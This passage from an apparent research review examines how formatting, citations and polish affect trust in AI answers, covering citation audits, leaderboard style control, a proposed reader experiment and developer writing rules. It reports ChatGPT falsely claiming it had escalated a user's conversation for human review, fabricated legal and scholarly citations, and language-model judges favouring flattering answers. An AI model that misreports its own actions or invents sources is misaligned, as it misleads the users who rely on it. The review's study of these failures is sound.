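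Sources supported an estimated 56.7% of the cited statements (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%), after correction for mistakes by the software that checked support. One summary included advice for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, though none of the cited pages gave that advice. Factual claims without a citation made up 20.8% of all statements.

The table compares the audits. They used different questions and different definitions of support, so the percentages don't show which systems are best.

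| Audit | Systems | Sources that exist or open | Citations or claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Ten search and deep-research systems | 82–95% | Not measured |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Biomedical agents, including Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 | 99% | 84% of real citations, at least in part |
| Onweller and colleagues | Eleven commercial models | 94–100% | 39–77% |
| Seo and colleagues | Ten models with search, March–April 2026 | 85–98% | 69%, including some that overstate or reverse the source |
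| Agnoli and colleagues | Google AI Overviews, September 2026 | Not measured | About 57% |

Summaries whose citations held up scored no better on the physicians' criteria than those whose citations didn't (a correlation of 0.01). The 320 summaries without citations earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, compared with 39.2% for those with citations. One explanation Agnoli and colleagues offer is that the system writes an answer first and then looks for pages that seem to match it.

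Part of this result has a less worrying explanation. Of the accuracy points the summaries lost, 89% were for omissions and only 11% for false statements. A source can confirm only what an answer states, so even perfect citations might have done little to raise these scores. Errors by the two automated judges would weaken the correlation further. The study is good evidence that citations don't indicate a complete answer, but weaker evidence that a supported statement is no more likely to be true than an unsupported one.

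Citations were also missing more often from summaries for high-risk questions, such as possible emergencies, where readers might most want them. About 18% of these summaries had none, compared with 6% for low-risk questions.

### Text that reads well but loses content

A source can be right next to an AI text and still be hard to use. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people an English text beside a version presented as a system's translation of it into Chinese and back. The researchers had actually prepared two versions: a ChatGPT-4 paraphrase that put easy reading first, and one in which a researcher restored content that the paraphrase had dropped. Participants rated the translation's quality from 1 to 7.

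| Original text | Words kept, easy version | Words kept, faithful version | Rating, easy version | Rating, faithful version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple stories | 38% | 71% | 5.27 | 5.85 |
| Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* | 14% | 45% | 5.21 | 5.23 |

("Words kept" is the overlap in content words between the original and the result, as a share of all the content words in either.)

People noticed that the easy version of simple stories had lost something, but they rated both versions of the *Meditations* the same, although the easy one had lost far more. They seem to have been unable to see, or unwilling to penalise, what was missing from a difficult text. This is not evidence that readability swayed them, because they did not prefer the easier version in either case.

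The evidence is limited because there were only two texts of each kind, and the simple and difficult ones also differed in subject and period. Mao and colleagues collected ratings of the easy and faithful versions at different times between 2023 and 2025, so participants were not randomly assigned to a version. The data are also compatible with a difference of up to 0.4 points for the difficult texts. But the result matches the vigilance theory, in which people catch errors by comparing a message with what they already understand. It also suggests that a summary of a legal judgment or a medical paper could lose important qualifications without its readers noticing.

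### Writing as a sign of effort

Before chatbots, a well-written document was some evidence of its author's ability and effort, because writing well took both. Economists call this a costly signal. Such a signal works only while it is harder to produce for people who lack the quality readers care about. The earlier hypothetical calculation showed how polish could lose its value as a signal when AI adds it to nearly every text, and two studies from 2025 provide real evidence on this.

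Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, analysed about two million manuscripts from the public repositories arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. They used the wording of abstracts to estimate which authors had used a language model, and treated later publication in a journal or at a conference as a sign of quality. Among manuscripts without signs of AI use, more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication, but among those with signs of AI use, it went with a lower chance.

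This doesn't show that AI made the research worse. Authors with weaker results may have relied more on AI to make them sound impressive, and reviewers may have marked down writing they suspected was AI-generated. The detection method also misjudges some papers. Whatever the cause, editors could no longer treat complex prose as a sign of good research. They also have more submissions to sort through, because authors posted more manuscripts after they began to use AI.

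*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs, were tailored to each job. Before language models were widely available, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications. Afterwards they were not, which suggests that employers had noticed the change and adjusted.

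Galdin and Silbert then built a model of this market and simulated what would happen if written applications revealed nothing about ability. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than in the market before AI, and the least able fifth 14% more often. These are simulated figures for an extreme case, not observed changes in hiring. They show that employers can stop trusting a worthless signal and still be worse off, because they have lost a way to find good applicants.

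In both studies, people used AI to present their own work. The results therefore concern what polish reveals about a human author, and a chatbot's answer doesn't have one.

### Four documents that looked official

The following cases show which features made each document seem authoritative. In three of them, the error began to come to light when someone checked one of those features. All of the cases became known because someone caught the error, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur.

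Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program that a vast number of devices use to transfer data. The project used to pay people who found security flaws. In *The I in LLM Stands for Intelligence* (2024), Stenberg describes a report of a memory error in curl that looked like the work of a competent researcher and included a proposed fix. He asked the sender for details, received confused answers that did not fit the code, and closed the report. Stenberg complains that well-written false reports do more damage than crude ones because developers take longer to rule them out. Developers have to investigate anything presented as a security report, since ignoring a real flaw could be dangerous.

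In *Death by a Thousand Slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI-generated junk and that only about 5% of all reports had identified a real vulnerability. Curl stopped paying for reports in January 2026. But in autumn 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers had sent the project a long list of possible faults found with AI tools, which led to dozens of corrections. Neither the use of AI nor a professional appearance was a good guide to a report's value.

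In 2025 the Australian government published a review by Deloitte of the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The government had paid about 440,000 Australian dollars for the work. Chris Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited a nonexistent book by a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. According to the Associated Press article *Deloitte to Partially Refund Australian Government for Report with Apparent AI-Generated Errors* (2025), Deloitte agreed to return part of its fee, and a corrected version disclosed the use of a language model.

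The firm's name and the government's publication of the review made it look as though several people had checked it, and the long reference list made it look scholarly. Rudge knew Crawford's field and caught the error because the title seemed out of place in it. The department maintained that the recommendations were unaffected. That may be true, but readers can no longer treat the references as evidence for the recommendations.

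Rao and colleagues mention *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York in which lawyers for an injured airline passenger filed a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, so the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce them. They submitted texts that ChatGPT had also written, with judges' names and case numbers. Castel asked the court that had supposedly decided one of the cases and learned that its number belonged to an unrelated case. He fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

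In this case, the lawyers were the first to be misled by the official format. Legal citations follow a strict format, and ChatGPT can produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist. The strict format also made the fabrication easy to prove, because each citation should lead to exactly one document. A vaguer claim, such as "courts have generally held", would have been harder to disprove.

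In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian without advanced mathematical training, spent about three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe they had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. When Brooks began to doubt this and wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for human review and had raised several critical flags. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the transcripts in *Practical Tips for Reducing Chatbot Psychosis* (2025). OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to escalate the conversation or flag it for review.

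The replies sounded plausible because they used the language of an internal procedure, with flags, reviews and escalation, and because ChatGPT is OpenAI's product. Brooks could not check the claim, since an outsider can't look up a company's internal process the way they can look up a docket number. Even Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, later admitted to wondering briefly whether the feature existed. Brooks stopped believing in the mathematics itself after he described it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which replied that it was very unlikely to be real.

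### Newer models are more often right

AI chatbots can still answer most questions correctly. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC news stories, most of them less than a day old (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. The best systems in earlier tests of this kind scored about 70% to 80%.

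As accuracy rises, a reader who trusts polished answers will be right more often, even if the polish itself is uninformative.

The improvement is smaller where readers need it most. The chatbots' scores fell by an average of 16 to 17 points when the questions had no answer options. When Suzgun and colleagues added a false detail to the question, models that had scored 88% to 96% on accurate questions scored 19% to 70%. The most vulnerable model answered as if the false detail were true 64% of the time. This is a realistic test because people often misremember details.

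Newer models don't always cite better, either. In the tests by Onweller and colleagues, the cited pages supported 77% of the claims by Claude Opus 4.5 but only 54% of those by its successor, Opus 4.6. The share was also lower for GPT-5.4 (48%) than for GPT-5.2 (59%), though it was higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (59%) than for Sonnet 4.5 (52%).

### Some readers distrust AI style

Some readers now treat a tidy, even-toned text as a warning sign. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026), 261 people in Japan rated the writers of short texts, then rated them again after being told that AI had written or edited some share of the text, from 0% to 100%. The higher the share, the more their ratings of the writer's trustworthiness and competence fell. People who knew more about AI were more tolerant.

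In 132 of 929 comments, participants gave a mechanical or unnatural style as a reason for distrust. GPT-4o had written all the texts, with light human editing, whatever the label said. Some participants who were told that a text was entirely human-written praised its author's skill or sincerity. Much of the distrust therefore came from the label rather than the writing, and participants may have noticed the "mechanical" style only once they had a reason to look for it.

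Experienced readers can be better at recognizing AI writing. In *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors of AI-Generated Text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five frequent ChatGPT users whether a human or an AI had written each of 300 articles. The group's majority vote was wrong on only one article.

Recognising AI writing is a different skill from recognising errors. It can help an editor decide which submissions to examine first, if AI-written submissions are worse on average. But it doesn't help someone reading a chatbot's answers, because all of them are AI-written. If that reader becomes more suspicious of the style, they will reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

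## How can an evaluation separate presentation from substance?

A vote for one chatbot's answer over another's doesn't show how much the voter was swayed by content or by appearance. Some leaderboards therefore use style control, a statistical correction that estimates how models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting. This has moved some models by several places. But style control only adjusts preference votes, so it can't show whether formatting leads people to accept wrong answers. An experiment on that question would need about 250 readers, each judging eight wrong answers. An automated audit can show whether a model formats its right answers differently from its wrong ones.

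### Subtracting style from votes

Leaderboards based on votes use the same formula as reward models, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their strengths, a and b. Style control adds a term for presentation:

P(A beats B) = σ(a − b + g·x)

Here x stands for the differences between the two answers in length, headings, lists and bold type, and g for their weights. To get g·x, multiply each difference by its weight and add the results. If the answers have the same style, x is zero and only the models' strengths matter.

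Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B. Its log-odds of winning are ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.405. If A's answers are longer and more heavily formatted, and style accounts for 0.30 of that 0.405, then 0.105 remains for the difference in strength. A's win rate after correcting for style is therefore σ(0.105) = 0.526, or about 53%. With style as its only advantage, A would have won about 57% of the votes against an equally strong model.

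The software estimates the models' strengths and the style weights together, choosing the values that make the recorded votes most likely. It can separate style from strength because a model's style varies from answer to answer. If model A wins less often when it writes the shorter answer, the software attributes the difference to length. A model that always wrote more than its rivals would provide little evidence of this kind, so its correction would depend mainly on votes on other models.

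Length-controlled win rates came earlier and work similarly. AlpacaEval, the benchmark that used GPT-4 as a judge, measures how often the judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline model's. The length-controlled version predicts how often the model would win if the answers were equally long. For example, if a model wins 55% of comparisons and length accounts for 0.30 of the log-odds, its corrected rate is about 48%, behind the baseline.

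The two methods measure length differently. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which introduced style control on the Chatbot Arena, divides the difference in length by the combined length. A 20-token difference therefore counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but as only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens. AlpacaEval divides the difference by its standard deviation and applies the function tanh, which levels off at 1. It gives both pairs the same value, and a difference of three standard deviations counts as 0.995, hardly more than the 0.96 for a difference of two.

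### How the rankings moved

LMSYS, the research group that started the Arena, published corrected rankings in August 2024. The table shows the overall ranks of some models before and after the correction.

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
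| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, had shared sixth place with much larger ones, and both fell. LMSYS writes that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but it stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard questions. Ranks are also a crude measure of the change because many models had nearly the same score, so a small correction could move one past several others.

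Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If LMSYS measured these features in standard deviations, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong model's would win about 56% of votes. An answer with one standard deviation more of each kind of formatting would win about 52%.

Formatting can still matter. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the three formatting weights added up to 0.211 instead of 0.074. Long answers tend to have more headings and lists, and the calculation that included length attributed most of the shared effect to it. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested counterfactual pairs and found that reward models strongly preferred the structured version and disagreed with the human majority only about 15% of the time, so a list can matter a good deal to people when the alternative is plain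 prose.

Users of a second leaderboard showed a similar preference for length. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users of a chat application compare an answer from the model they are talking to with one from another model. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%, with the rest presumably ties. Correcting for style moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

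Scale AI also corrects for loading time, because users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Its researchers suggest that people associate a longer wait with a more thorough answer, but acknowledge that something they didn't measure could explain the pattern. If they are right, users treat a longer wait, like a longer answer, as a sign of effort.

On the same leaderboard, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini looked worse than models that returned headings and lists, because they often returned plain text when Scale AI's software called them. The plain text had more to do with how the software requested the answers than with what the models knew, which is a clear reason to correct for formatting. Correcting for formatting alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth, but it was ninth again after the corrections for length and loading time.

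### The Arena's present practice

Arena publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made the search ranking without style control the default in August 2025 because style had different effects in search. This implies that the ranking with style control was the default for ordinary chat.

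In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from a new kind of comparison that interrupts a user's conversation with one model. In these votes, users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the formula. This method can adjust for any bias that somebody has noticed and can measure.

Outsiders can check the calculation because LMArena, as the company was then called, released its ranking software and 140,000 conversations with the length and formatting counts needed for style control (LMArena, 2025). The company also found that the style weights had been fairly stable over time, so voters showed no sign of learning to discount length and formatting. Employers on Freelancer.com did stop paying more for tailored applications, but they find out how well a worker does the job, while Arena voters may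 never learn which answer was right.

### What the correction gets wrong

Style control can penalise a model for being helpful. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and better. If, in the example of the 60% win rate, only 0.10 of the 0.30 came from length itself and the rest from useful content that longer answers tend to contain, the proper correction would leave A with 58% of votes, not 53%.

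Randomly assigning styles to answers would solve this problem, and LMSYS said it hoped to run such trials. But the trials could not settle whether a ranking should subtract the effect of formatting. If headings help someone find a dose quickly, they should count in a ranking of usefulness but not in one of medical knowledge. Publishing rankings with and without the adjustment lets readers choose between them.

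The correction also can't account for features that nobody has measured. Replacing "slow flow" with "viscous creep" in the glass example barely changes the length and leaves the number of headings the same. Arena has shown how to add less obvious features by having a language model label the tone of each answer and by counting emojis. Correcting for these as well lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7.

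Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except "negative". The dry tone of an official report apparently gave no advantage in these votes, although this may be partly because some users wanted a joke or a story.

A language model could label technical terms in the same way. False precision is harder to measure, because the claim that 87% of old panes are thicker at the bottom is falsely precise only if nobody has found that figure. Software that counted percentages would penalise real statistics too.

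The most important limit for credibility is that a vote shows which answer someone preferred, but not whether they believed it. If voters miss an error, their votes still count toward the model's score after the correction, because the formula can't distinguish an unnoticed error from real quality. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models rate answers with deliberate flaws, and found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than they deserved.

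### A direct test with readers

To find out whether formatting inflates credibility, researchers could give people right and wrong answers in two forms and see which ones they accept. The wrong claim about glass and its correct counterpart could look like this:

| | Plain form | Report form |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Many old window panes are thicker at the bottom because glass slowly flows downwards. | **Technical Note: Historic Glazing**<br>1. Observation: Many historic panes exhibit greater basal thickness.<br>2. Cause: Gradual downward creep of the glass. |
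| Correct | Many old window panes are thicker at the bottom because early sheets were uneven and glaziers often put the heavier edge there. | **Technical Note: Historic Glazing**<br>1. Observation: Many historic panes exhibit greater basal thickness.<br>2. Cause: Non-uniform early sheets, often installed with the heavier edge at the base. |

These versions contain no invented statistic or source, unlike the earlier report on glass. Citations and figures add claims, so they need a separate condition. The test could also separate the effect of layout from that of vocabulary by adding a plain-language list and a technical paragraph, though this would require more participants.

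Rewriting can easily change the content. "Soda-lime silicate glass", from the earlier report, specifies a composition that the plain sentence doesn't mention, and a reader who knows about glass could use that detail to judge the claim. To catch such changes, two people could work separately, one listing every claim in the plain version and the other listing every claim in the report version. An expert would then compare the lists and confirm which answers are right. The researchers should discard mismatched pairs before collecting any data, so that the results can't influence which pairs they keep.

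Each participant would judge 16 answers to different questions, eight right and eight wrong, all in the same form. Showing everyone both forms would require fewer participants but would draw attention to the difference. Irrelevant neuroscience, for example, had a larger effect when participants saw texts both with and without it. Showing each participant one form is also closer to ordinary use, because people who use one chatbot mostly see one style.

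Participants should earn money for accuracy, as they did in the study by Palod and colleagues, so that accepting everything lowers their earnings. Payment may also make people more careful than they would be at home, and the vigilance theory predicts that formatting influences careful readers less. A second group paid a flat fee would show how much paying for accuracy changes the influence of formatting.

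The researchers also have to decide what to tell participants about how many answers are wrong. People who know that half are wrong will be more suspicious than ordinary chatbot users. Telling them only that some are wrong would be closer to normal use. Making 90% of the answers right would be even more realistic, but each person would then judge only one or two wrong ones.

It would help to ask participants what they know before showing them an answer. Palod and colleagues did this, and people who said they knew the solution had to give it first. In the group that saw only the AI's answers, 80% of judgments were correct when participants said they knew the solution and 47% when they said they couldn't solve the problem. If formatting mainly influences people who can't judge the content, averaging their results with those of people who can would understate its effect on them.

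The main outcome would be the false acceptance rate F, the share of wrong answers that people accept. The hit rate H and d′ would show whether the report form makes readers worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or only more willing to accept any answer.

### How many readers it would take

Suppose people accept 40% of wrong answers in plain form, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 48% in report form. They want an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the rise is real (80% power). The number of independent judgments needed for each form is:

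n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.40 and p₂ = 0.48, n is 7.84 × 0.4896 / 0.0064, or about 600.

But judgments by the same person aren't independent, because some people accept more answers of every kind. If each person judges m wrong answers and any two of those judgments correlate at ρ, the researchers need 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many judgments as they would if all were independent. With eight wrong answers and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.7. The researchers then need about 1,020 judgments for each form, which takes 128 people per form and 256 in all.

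The correlation is an assumption, and a pilot study should check it. If the correlation were 0.2, the factor would be 2.4, and each form would need 180 people.

Published experiments on AI answers have had less power to detect such a rise. The table shows the smallest rise from 40% that each design could detect with 80% power, assuming the same correlation of 0.1.

| Study | Judgments of wrong answers per condition | Smallest detectable rise |
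|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues | 100, from 25 people | 22 points |
| Kim and colleagues | 308, from 308 people | 11 points |
| Proposed test | 1,024, from 128 people | 8 points |

Palod and colleagues' design would have detected a rise of 8 points only about one time in six. Fan and colleagues collected far more data, but only about 49 ratings of wrong answers for each combination of features they tested.

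Even with 256 people, the test would measure discrimination only roughly. If people accepted about 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the margin of error on the difference in d′ between the two forms would be about ±0.15 to ±0.21. The margin is smaller if the correlation comes from some people readily accepting right and wrong answers alike, because that tendency cancels out of d′. Finding no difference in d′ could therefore rule out a large loss of discrimination, but not a small one.

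The number of questions matters as well as the number of people, because formatting might make one wrong answer much more convincing and another less so. If its true effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average across eight questions would have a margin of error of about ±7 points, however many people took part. With 80 questions, it would be about ±2 points. Palod and colleagues compromised by giving everyone the same four questions and drawing another four at random from a larger set.

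### Auditing a model's formatting

An experiment with matched answers can't show how often a real chatbot puts its errors in report form. For that, researchers have to compare the formatting of its right and wrong answers, which, as the scarcity of evidence on headings and jargon shows, few have done. Software could do most of the work:

1. Collect questions with answers that a program can check, from several subjects and at several levels of difficulty.
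2. Ask each question about ten times, worded as an ordinary user would word it and with no instructions about format.
3. Extract the final answer and mark it right or wrong without using the rest of the text.
4. Count words, headings, list items, bold phrases, technical terms, figures and citations.
5. Compare these counts for right and wrong answers, first overall and then among answers to the same question.

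Some features of presentation are easy to measure. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured length in tokens and used a yes-or-no label for lists. Identifying technical terms requires a word list or a language model, and people should check a sample of the model's labels.

The result shows how much a reader could learn from each cue. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and uses headings in 62% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' theorem, an answer with headings has an 80.5% chance of being right, so seeing headings should barely change a reader's confidence in the answer. If the chatbot used headings in 70% of its right answers and 35% of its wrong ones, the chance would be 89%, and a reader would have some reason to trust headings.

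The comparison within questions matters because difficulty can affect both formatting and accuracy. In this invented example, whether an answer is formatted has no bearing on its accuracy at either level of difficulty:

| | Formatted answers | Formatted answers that are right | Plain answers | Plain answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easy questions | 100 | 95% | 400 | 95% |
| 500 hard questions | 400 | 50% | 100 | 50% |
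| All questions | 500 | 59% | 500 | 86% |

Overall, the formatted answers are much less accurate, because the model formats most of its answers to hard questions. The overall figures matter to a reader who can't tell how hard a question is, and in this case that reader should be warier of formatted answers. The figures within each difficulty level matter to a developer who wants to know whether the model formats wrong answers more often than right ones when the questions are equally hard, which it doesn't do in this example.

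Auditing a more accurate model takes more questions because the model makes fewer errors. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and uses headings in 65% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 830 wrong answers, which means asking about 8,300 questions. Asking the same question ten times would provide less information than asking ten different questions, since the model often formats repeated answers alike.

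Biased marking can make formatting look like a sign of accuracy when it isn't. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and uses headings in 60% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If a language model marks the answers and passes a tenth of the wrong ones with headings, but makes no other mistakes, 60.6% of the answers marked right will have headings, compared with 57.4% of those marked wrong. The audit should therefore check final answers with a program or remove the formatting before anyone marks them.

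Questions with checkable answers also tend to differ from the ones people ask a chatbot. A model may answer an exam question in one line but use five headings to answer a question about medication. The audit should test the product people use, since Scale AI found that some models returned plain text through the programming interface.

### Letting language models judge

If researchers save money by using language models to check that two versions are equally good, or to stand in for readers, the models may favor the formatting under study. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that language-model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

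Using several judges doesn't solve this if they share a bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between answers that flattered the user and answers that didn't. The models chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Anyone who saw only the models' choices might have taken their agreement as confirmation that the flattering answers were better. GPT-4o was also judging answers it had written.

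Using language models to simulate readers from the general public raises another problem. The experiment needs readers who can't easily tell whether an answer is right, and a model may be able to. It can be instructed to respond as if it couldn't, but its responses may then reflect the common belief that technical language impresses people, whether or not that belief is true. The experiments on brain images and charts show that such beliefs can be far from how readers actually behave.

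Simulation can also make results look more precise than they are. If the judgments of any two simulated readers correlate at 0.5, the correction for repeated judgments implies that a thousand of them provide about as much information as two independent ones. Researchers could test a simulation by using it to repeat an experiment already done with people, such as the one by Kim and colleagues, provided the published results weren't in the model's training data. Until a simulation passes such tests, it is best used to prepare an experiment, for example by finding ambiguous questions or a rewrite that gives away the answer.

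## Which writing rules and displays help readers judge AI output?

Developers who find that a model's presentation misleads people still have to decide how it should write instead. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish rules on formatting and confidence, and government writers, intelligence analysts and medical reviewers have worked on similar problems for longer. In experiments, passages from a source helped people reject wrong answers. A first-person "I'm not sure" made people more cautious, but not clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Rules against false precision and official-sounding language are sensible but largely untested.

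### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, the default format is Markdown, with headings, bold type and tables available. The formatting rule covers how to produce these features correctly, but not when an answer needs them. A separate rule on length favours thorough answers while discouraging "uninformative or redundant text".

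Under OpenAI's rules, a model should express uncertainty whenever this "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and do so more explicitly when an error could cause serious harm. It should normally use everyday phrases such as "I think" instead of percentages, and it should round any numbers it is unsure of. In an example about large animals that died out in the last ice age, OpenAI accepts "over 100 species" and rejects "127 species". If much of an answer is uncertain, the model can put a qualifier beside the doubtful part or at the end.

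OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't settle when a model should hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 10, 8, 0, −5 and −10 points. If p is the chance that the answer is right, stating it confidently beats hedging when

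10p − 10(1 − p) > 8p − 5(1 − p)

This holds when p is above 71%. A hedged answer beats no answer when p is above 38%. If the question is about a drug dose and the two wrong outcomes lose 20 and 50 points instead, the thresholds rise to 94% and 71%. A model that used the same threshold for film trivia and drug doses would therefore be too cautious about the trivia or too bold about the doses.

The *Model Spec* also requires models to be open about their actions. This would rule out a reply like the one Allan Brooks received, in which ChatGPT claimed to have escalated the conversation for human review.

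Anthropic has chosen a different default for formatting. It told its Claude 4 models to write reports and explanations in prose, without bullet points unless the user asked for them. These standing instructions were in the system prompts it published in 2025, which a model receives before the user's message. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic also asks the model to be calibrated and open about how confident it is. The reader experiments can't show which default helps readers judge better, because none of them changed only the headings or bullet points in a chatbot's answer.

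Product updates have also changed these habits. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats, and a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant led to fewer "overly long or bullet-heavy responses". In August 2026 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the *Model Spec*. Removing caveats makes answers easier to read, but it helps readers judge them only if the useful caveats stay.

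OpenAI tested how well its models follow the *Model Spec* as a whole, using 596 prompts (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. These totals cover everything from refusals to tone, so they don't show how often a model expresses uncertainty correctly. The test averages fewer than three prompts for each of the 225 clauses it covers, which is too few to judge compliance with any single rule.

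GPT-5 Thinking, the model with the highest score, was also the grader. Guo and Wolfe had people check the prompts and scoring instructions, but the model may still have given higher scores to answers like its own. Even perfect compliance with the rules would not show that they help readers.

### Standards from other fields

The US Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires federal agencies to write clearly when they explain public services, benefits or legal requirements. Under ISO 24495-1, a 2023 international standard, readers should be able to get what they need, find it easily, understand it and use it. Both base presentation on what the reader needs to do, which gives a writer a reason to number the steps of an application but not three loosely related remarks. A false statement could still satisfy both, because neither requires the presentation to reflect how strong the evidence is.

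US intelligence agencies follow a directive called ICD 203, which requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and separate what the sources report from what they infer. The directive also gives probability words fixed meanings, such as 55% to 80% for "likely" and 80% to 95% for "very likely". Confidence in a judgment is different from the likelihood of an event, since an analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Analysts must not put the two in the same sentence, because readers may confuse them.

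Fixed meanings don't help much if readers don't know them. In 2019 Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the ICD 203 terms online with 924 people. Readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 32% of the time without any guidance, and 66% of the time when the probability range appeared in brackets after the word. Putting the definitions in a link or a pop-up did not substantially help.

This is a reason to doubt OpenAI's default against percentages, at least for forecasts and other questions where a number is meaningful. But a percentage is useful only if the model can estimate it well. Otherwise, replacing a vague word with "87% likely" adds false precision.

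Medical reviewers often use GRADE, which rates the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. A treatment can therefore have high-certainty evidence for pain relief and low-certainty evidence for rare side effects, a difference that one label for the whole report would hide. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as bias, inconsistent results or imprecise estimates, and may raise it for reasons such as a very large effect.

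GRADE requires reviewers to give reasons for their ratings, but a 2016 analysis by Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues found that the ratings were poor at predicting whether an estimate would stay stable as new studies appeared. An AI system that printed "certainty: moderate" without doing any of the reviewing would gain credibility from GRADE's reputation, though its rating would have even less support than a reviewer's.

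### Jargon, glossaries and headings

Trials of plain-language summaries show that some common aids don't help readers. *How to Put It Plainly?* (Kerwer, Stoll and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in which 2,288 and 2,211 people read summaries of psychological research and answered questions about them. Replacing technical terms with everyday words helped. Keeping the terms and adding a glossary made the summaries seem easier, but readers may have learned slightly less from them.

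Explaining the statistics often made summaries harder to understand. When a complex summary gave a result both as a number and in words ("This is a medium-sized relationship"), people answered 68.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 61.8% when it also had a glossary of statistical terms. People also found summaries with such a glossary harder to read.

The researchers also tested subheadings. Complex summaries seemed a little more accessible with subheadings (an average rating of 5.87) than without (5.66), but the share of correct answers was about the same (67.1% with, 67.8% without). Subheadings did not make simpler summaries seem more accessible, and again people learned no more from them. Subheadings may still help someone find one fact in a long document, but these results suggest that a reader's sense that a structured text is clearer is a poor guide to how much they have learned.

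For complex summaries, a longer account of the research method also lowered the share of correct answers, from 70.1% to 64.8%. Kerwer and colleagues suggest that the added text led people to expect an effect that one of the studies had not found. This result is a reason to be cautious about attaching a standard paragraph on evidence quality to every AI answer. However, the experiments measured what people learned from summaries of real research, not whether they could spot a false one.

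### Saying "I'm not sure"

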